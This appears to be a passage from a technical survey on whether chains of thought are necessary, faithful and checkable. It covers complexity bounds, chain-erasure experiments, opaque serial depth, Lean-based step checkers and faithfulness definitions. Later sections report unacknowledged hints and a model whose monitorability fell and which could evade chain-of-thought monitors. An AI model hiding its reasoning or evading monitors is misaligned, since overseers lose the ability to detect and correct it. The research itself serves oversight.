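In the third row, a circuit can count the odd permutations to find whether the product is odd or even, which halves the number of possible answers. The ceiling also depends on the input distribution. If almost every input contains at most three non-identity elements, a shallow circuit can find and multiply them, so even A5 has a ceiling close to 1.

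With constant precision, parity can replace A5. The probability that a transformer correctly computes the parity of random bits is then at most 1/2 plus a tiny term, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a similar limit for finding the end of a chain of edges. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can reliably find the end after generating only a constant number of tokens, at least for some input distributions. A single layer is enough if the transformer can generate the steps along the chain. They state the limit for sampled answers, but it also applies to greedy decoding because a shallow circuit can compute the argmax too.

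A finished chain can also serve as a certificate that a shallow circuit can verify, even if such a circuit can't produce the chain. The circuit tests in parallel whether each running product equals the previous one times the next element, then combines the results with one AND gate. This works only if each step follows from the earlier text by a shallow computation. If the chain contained only the final product, a shallow circuit that could check it could also solve the task by checking all 60 possible answers.

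### Erasing the chains of small transformers

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on these groups. With a chain, four-layer models reached 1.000 accuracy on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to chance (1/60 ≈ 0.0167). Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed their chain, scoring 0.709 to 0.804 with it and at most 0.019 without it.

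Other models had to answer in one pass. Their training target at every position was the correct running product, so a lack of feedback can't explain their failure. Models with two layers tracked the product for about 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. The theorems are asymptotic, so they guarantee failure for sufficiently long inputs but don't give the length. A deep model may therefore need no chain of thought on the inputs people give it in practice.

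Some failures came from training, not from a limit on what the models can compute. On A4 × Z5, models without a chain scored 1/4, the best that counting alone can do, even though shallow circuits can solve the task. In another experiment, models trained to write only every second running product, or even fewer, all did no better than guessing. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input, but a chain with every second product also grows with the input. Each of its steps only has to combine three permutations, which one pass can easily do, so the result shows that such chains are hard to learn.

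### Erasing the chains of open reasoning models

The researchers also gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler or no chain, no model exceeded 3%. But the same happened on the two groups whose ceiling is 1, so the ceiling can't be the reason. A lookup table would solve A5 too if the length were fixed at four.

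In tests on mathematics benchmarks, each model wrote its chain by sampling at temperature 0.6. The researchers then edited the chain and made the model answer immediately by greedy decoding. They tested Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, and also tested Qwen3-32B on competition problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. Without their chains, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500.

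Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045. By the locality theorem, this proves that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the unordered sentences. The model probably only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

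The researchers attribute this drop to the serial work that putting the tokens back in order would require, but their theorems don't establish that. They construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly when the chains aren't shuffled. One keeps its full accuracy after a token shuffle because it picks the most frequent token. The other outputs a fixed answer if the chain is out of order, so its accuracy falls almost to that of guessing. A drop after shuffling can therefore result from how the model reads its chain.

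Cutting the chain short gave similar results. When Qwen3-32B could read only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, it was right 33% of the time, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. With the first three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%.

Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or AIME. The definition of a ceiling doesn't directly apply to them because they are finite lists of problems, and a large enough circuit could store all the answers. The experiments show that these trained models rely on the content of their chains, but don't prove that every model of the same size would have to.

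### Measuring depth in numbers

A shallow circuit has constant depth, but that constant could be ten or ten thousand. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure, opaque serial depth, that gives a number for a specific architecture. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, these points are the tokens.

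The definition covers every circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function such as ReLU to one number. Each circuit has a longest path between the points marked as readable, and the measure is the length of that path in the circuit where it is shortest.

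Finding the best circuit is usually infeasible, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound. For example, in a feed-forward network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, adding four numbers takes two levels, since the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

| Part | Multiplication | Addition | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
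| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the length of the text:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log2 T | 8,754 |
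| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log2 T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 20 levels to the largest model, while writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 11.7 million levels in total. However, the model's computation has to pass through a readable token at least every 11,662 levels. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling hardly affects the bound. For instance, the argmax over 50,000 logits takes 16 levels of pairwise comparisons.

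An upper bound on depth proves that the model can't do a computation that needs more depth without outputting intermediate tokens. It doesn't prove that the model has or uses that much depth, because a much shallower circuit might compute the same function. A bound of 11,662 also rules out very little, since a million permutations can be multiplied together in only 20 rounds of pairwise multiplication. If the network had learned to use its depth efficiently, it could do a great deal of reasoning between two tokens.

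Upper bounds need to be compared with similar care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes the bounds automatically, but its results for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model of their own design, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but their model had only 28 layers and they evaluated it on a 512-token text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program and obtained 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the larger 31B version.

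### What counts as readable

The result also depends heavily on which parts of the computation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4, fills a block with random tokens and then revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token at a time. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the embeddings of the likely tokens.

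If these vectors are unreadable, a computation can run through all 48 steps without a readable point, and the upper bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces the larger bound to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the information in each vector to a few tokens. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 0.03, didn't reduce the model's scores on their benchmarks. Most of the tokens above the threshold matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were similar in meaning. These results support the lower figure for the model as currently trained. Engels and colleagues warn that it may not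 hold for models with other training or architectures.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid testing readability by using a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts as readable if the model learned to produce human-understandable data there in pretraining, if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, and if nobody has changed the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

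L · (4 · ⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 · (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the maximum has grown slowly in recent years. Models that feed back their internal vectors instead of tokens could far exceed this, because each such step adds the depth of another forward pass. But the measure stays the same if reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought illegible, or if a model learns to do several reasoning steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate before deciding what to train. They also consider DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high value a flaw in the definition, because it comes from long sequences of operations that involve very little computation.

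For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has said that GPT-6 Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. They consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

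## Which guarantees about chains of thought are missing

A model that has to write down intermediate steps need not write true ones. The necessity theorem and the bounds on opaque serial depth limit what a model can compute without writing tokens, but they put no limit on what the tokens mean. People who read a chain of thought to judge a model usually want one or more of these guarantees:

| Guarantee | What blocks a proof |
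|---|---|
| Every step is valid | Someone first has to translate the sentences into logic, and the translation can be wrong. |
| The answer follows from the chain | The model can give an answer that the chain doesn't support, and deciding what the chain supports again takes a translation. |
| The chain states the real causes of the answer (faithfulness) | The causes lie in the network's internal computation, and there is no agreed definition of stating them. |
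| A reader would notice harmful reasoning | The claim depends on the reader, and neither "readable" nor "harmful" has a formal definition. |

Greedy decoding helps with the first two guarantees because it gives a checker only one chain and one answer to examine per prompt. It doesn't help with the last two, which concern what the text means and how the model arrived at it.

### Checking steps by translating them into logic

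A step checker tests whether each sentence in a finished chain follows from what came before. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) is a step checker for reasoning about rules, law and medicine. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 determines whether the earlier formulas imply the new one, contradict it, or do neither. If they do neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. The step passes if the solver can derive it once that premise is added.

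In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

1. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone. The checker adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes.
2. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies" follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers everyone under 21.
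3. "Charlie qualifies" follows from these steps and the fact that he lives with Bob.

The example also shows how easily a translation can leave something out. Feng and colleagues write that the checker would find a contradiction if the first step had said "at most 15". But the added premise gives only an upper limit on Charlie's age, and "at most 18" is compatible with "at most 15". To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit.

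With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator, the checker gave these results:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but on the biomedical questions it raises the share of right answers by only three percentage points. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how many invalid steps the checker accepted. When the checker could not add premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed, so nearly every pass depends on premises that a language model supplied. A second language model judged 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises unacceptable.

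Checkers for mathematics often use Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Safe* (2025) turns each step of a chain into a Lean statement. If a step transforms an inequality, the statement has the old inequality as its premise and the new one as its goal. Its translator can mark a step as needing no check or as something Lean can't handle, so some steps may go unchecked.

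Many steps are never proved. In the best configuration of *ProofFlow* (2025), 53.3% of proof steps were processed without an error, and the translator was the main source of failure. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites the FormalMATH benchmark, in which 60.7% of the statements that were valid Lean code failed a check of their meaning.

### Where translation fails

Lean can prove a statement, but it can't tell whether the statement means the same as the original sentence. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three kinds of mistranslation:

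- **Error induction** turns a valid step into a false statement.
- **Silent correction** turns an invalid step into a true statement.
- **Semantic drift** changes the meaning in some other way.

Silent correction is the most dangerous for a step checker because it makes the checker accept an error. In one example, the researchers' program took a step that started from 3^x = 5 and made it invalid by changing the number 45 to 51. A translator named Kimina then declared x to be a natural number, though it had correctly let x be a real number when translating the original step. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from a premise that can't be true, so the invalid step became provable.

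Cornish and colleagues tested eight translators on 12,784 steps from chains that human experts had found free of errors. They paired each step with a version that a language model had altered to make it invalid. Four translators were small models trained for this job, and all four often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, also did this the most. The other four were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they did it much less. Cornish and colleagues think the specialised models learned to produce provable statements as well as accurate ones.

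The test can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a program that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar pattern in proofs by students of linear algebra. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones when translating them into Lean. In 12 cases, a small slip by the student, such as a missing transpose, kept the Lean code from compiling, and the system fixed the slip so that it would. The system also rejected 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. Such errors add up over a whole proof, and the system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

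Further tests can catch some mistranslations. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checks statements numerically and tests whether they are vacuous, which should expose a premise like 3^x = 5, which no natural number x satisfies. A statement that passes may still cover fewer cases than the original sentence. A failed check doesn't prove that the reasoning was wrong. According to *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), the cause may also be a missing dependency, a translation error or a logical vocabulary that is too small.

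### Proving the answer instead of the chain

For some tasks, a verifier can ignore the chain and check the answer directly. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that looks for loop invariants, properties that hold on every pass through a program's loop. The system translates the model's reasoning into logic to find mistakes and give feedback. The translator sometimes flags correct steps and misses wrong ones, but Frama-C, an established verification tool, checks the final invariant, so bad feedback can't make the system accept a wrong one.

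Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, propose training models to prove their own answers. They call these self-proving models. Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42. The model answers 6 and adds the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that

3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6

Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The check doesn't depend on how the model found these numbers.

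In general, the proof can be a conversation in which the verifier asks questions. Soundness holds for every input, meaning that no model can convince the verifier of a wrong answer, although there is usually a tiny chance of error if the verifier chooses its questions at random. Success holds only on average: with high probability over a given distribution of inputs, the trained model gives the right answer and proves it. Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods, learning from transcripts of conversations that the verifier accepted and reinforcement learning with feedback from the verifier.

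Greedy decoding can be a disadvantage when the proof is a single message. If the verifier rejects it, running the model again produces the same message, whereas sampling might produce a valid proof.

Self-proving models need tasks with an exact specification, which rules out most questions of law, medicine or ethics. The guarantee also covers only the answer, so a model could reason in a way that would alarm its developer and still prove that it computed a greatest common divisor correctly.

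### When the answer departs from the chain

A reader who approves of a chain of thought also needs the model's answer to follow it. For a single prompt under greedy decoding, anyone can check this by running the model and comparing the answer with the chain. For sampled answers, Wadhwa and colleagues add a finished chain to the prompt and use BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer violates a property.

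The experiment covered two reasoning models, with 50 chains sampled for each of 10 prompts per task. A chain counts as safe on the toxicity task if it contains a decision to refuse, and on the code task if its last code draft passes the security checker. The answer counts as risky above the same 10% threshold used for prompts.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Safe chains with a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
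| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

The figures for toxicity are low, but BEAVER certified only 45 of the 103 answers as safe for the first model and 1 of the 301 for the second. Most cases stayed undecided because a refusal can take many forms, each too improbable for BEAVER to examine.

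The high figures for code are also less alarming than they look. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The chain therefore didn't show the risk, but the answer didn't reverse a decision to write secure code.

For the first model, 9 of the 10 code prompts led to risky answers after some chains of thought and safe answers after others. Testing only the greedy chain would miss this. All the bounds are for answers sampled at temperature 1, so the greedy answer may be harmless even where BEAVER certifies a risk.

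### Why fixing the text doesn't fix its meaning

Greedy decoding determines which tokens the model writes, but the model may use a token in a way unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Suppose two models must say whether 1011 has an odd or even number of ones, and each writes a sentence after every bit.

| Bit | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I read 1, so the count is odd. | I read 1, so the count is even. |
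| 0 | I read 0, so the count is odd. | I read 0, so the count is even. |
| 1 | I read 1, so the count is even. | I read 1, so the count is odd. |
| 1 | I read 1, so the count is odd. | I read 1, so the count is even. |
| Answer | odd | odd |

In its chain of thought, the second model writes "even" when the count is odd and "odd" when it is even, then switches back for the answer. Its answers are always right, although everything it writes about the count before the answer is false.

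A proof by induction that the first model is correct also works for the second if we swap the two words. The second model needs its chain just as much as the first, because no fixed-precision transformer can compute the parity of long random strings much better than chance without one. Erasing the chain's false sentences would therefore reduce the model's accuracy on such strings to near chance. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or readable by humans.

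A model could compute its answer directly from the prompt and also write a correct and complete chain of thought that has no effect on the answer. A step checker would still pass that chain.

### Three definitions of faithfulness

A proof of faithfulness would need a formal definition. Let c(x) be the greedy chain for the prompt x, and let a(x, c) be the answer the model gives after reading the prompt and a chain c. The model's ordinary answer is then f(x) = a(x, c(x)). There are three main candidates:

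- **Causal:** the answer depends on what the chain says. If someone changes a relevant part of the chain to get c′, then a(x, c′) differs from f(x).
- **Counterfactual:** the chain mentions whatever in the prompt decided the answer. If removing a feature of x gives a prompt x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), then c(x) mentions that feature.
- **Simulatability:** a reader of c(x) can predict the model's answer to x and to related prompts.

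Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a test for readability that is close to simulatability. Under this test, a part of the computation counts as interpretable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at that part alone. They acknowledge that no precise technical definition exists yet.

A chain of thought can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt includes a note that a professor prefers option B. One model always picks the option the professor prefers, but its chain gives other arguments for B, and the model copies its answer from the end of the chain. A second model also picks the professor's option and says so in its chain, but takes its answer directly from the note.

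| Model | Causal | Counterfactual | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the note, gives other arguments, copies the answer from the chain | yes | no | no |
| Follows the note, admits it, takes the answer from the note | no | yes | yes |
| Swaps "odd" and "even" | yes | yes | no |

For the first model, changing B to C at the end of the chain changes the answer, so the chain is causally relevant. But removing the note can also change the answer, and the chain never mentions the note. Someone reading the chain would therefore wrongly expect the model to choose B without the note.

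The model that swaps "odd" and "even" produces a chain of thought that mentions every bit, and changing the chain's last sentence changes the model's answer. Its simulatability depends on the reader, because someone who takes that sentence literally always predicts the wrong answer, while someone who knows about the swap always predicts the right one.

Greedy decoding makes the causal and counterfactual tests repeatable, at least on a fixed machine, but it can also make them too sensitive. If the top two logits are nearly tied, an extra space in the prompt may change the answer. Under the counterfactual definition, a faithful chain would then have to mention the space. Whoever runs the tests also has to decide which changes to try and whether a sentence counts as mentioning a feature, and the second decision again depends on what the sentence means.

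### How often chains mention a planted cause

Most experiments use the counterfactual definition, because researchers can add a cause to the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biased prompt can distort a model's reasoning without the chain mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases.

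*Lie to Me* (2026) measured acknowledgement separately in the chain of thought and in the text of the answer:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the chain | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |

Someone who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never learn that a hint was involved. The chains seem to acknowledge hints much more often, but a single percentage means little, since the rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 39% in one paper and 95.5% in the other. *Lie to Me* warns that the two papers used different questions, hints and ways of classifying the responses. Acknowledging a hint is also weaker than stating that it decided the answer. These experiments can detect only causes that the experimenters planted.

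### Whether a reader would notice harmful reasoning

Developers measure this property as monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the change as a decrease in the incriminating information the chain contains when the model misbehaves. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company called the decrease "substantial" and found lower monitorability than in GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

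OpenAI also says that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and its alignment tests suggest that, overall, Astra breaks safety and security rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can behave better on average while its chain of thought reveals less about the cases where it misbehaves. These results come from particular test scenarios, so they can't guarantee that a monitor would detect harmful reasoning in a new one.

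Readability can also change with architecture and training. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until the reasoning became completely opaque. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains to be readable as long as training to imitate human text mostly shapes them. They think much heavier use of reinforcement learning could make chains harder to read, because it also rewards chains for being useful.

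### Whether statistical assurance is enough

When the question is whether the steps in a chain are valid, it is often reasonable to accept a low enough measured error rate instead of a proof. Suppose 5% of chains contain an invalid step, and a checker accepts 20% of those chains and 80% of the valid ones. Then about 1.3% of the accepted chains are invalid, roughly a quarter of the original rate, but the checker rejects 23% of all chains.

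Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, derive a formal guarantee on the error rate of the answers their system accepts. The system samples many answers to a problem, groups the equivalent ones, and tries to prove each group's answer in Lean. It accepts a proved answer only if the proofs cover enough of the samples and it clearly outweighs the most popular unproved answer. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers calibrate the system on problems with known answers. A standard statistical bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

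With a 7-billion-parameter translator, Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. A manual audit found that about 43% of those proofs matched the problem, while the others proved trivial identities or true but irrelevant statements. The proved answer was right 96% of the time when the proofs covered most of the samples, but only 20% when they covered few.

With this translator, the more cautious form of the guarantee failed on all 20 random splits of the data. With a translator specialised for proving, it succeeded on 17, and the system accepted about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy. The guarantee is much weaker than that accuracy. In the main experiment, it allowed an error rate of up to 15%, while choosing the most common answer was already right 91% of the time.

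The guarantee also requires that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems and that nobody changes the system after calibration. Training a model against a checker breaks the second condition. Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT's verdicts to fine-tune a model, which raised its rate of logically consistent chains by a relative 18%. Such training could also teach a model to make the kinds of errors the checker misses, so a developer would have to measure the error rate again after training.

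Guarantees about rare harms require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses harmful reasoning in fewer than one in a million chains, a developer would need about three million randomly chosen chains with no misses. The developer would also need another way to tell which of those chains contained harmful reasoning.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure, even when failures are common, because there is usually no independent record of what caused the answer in an ordinary chain. Bourigault and colleagues could count errors because MATH-500 includes the correct answers, and the hint experiments work because the researchers know which hints they planted. Reverse-engineering the network could in principle show what caused an answer, but so far the proofs built that way cover only very small models.
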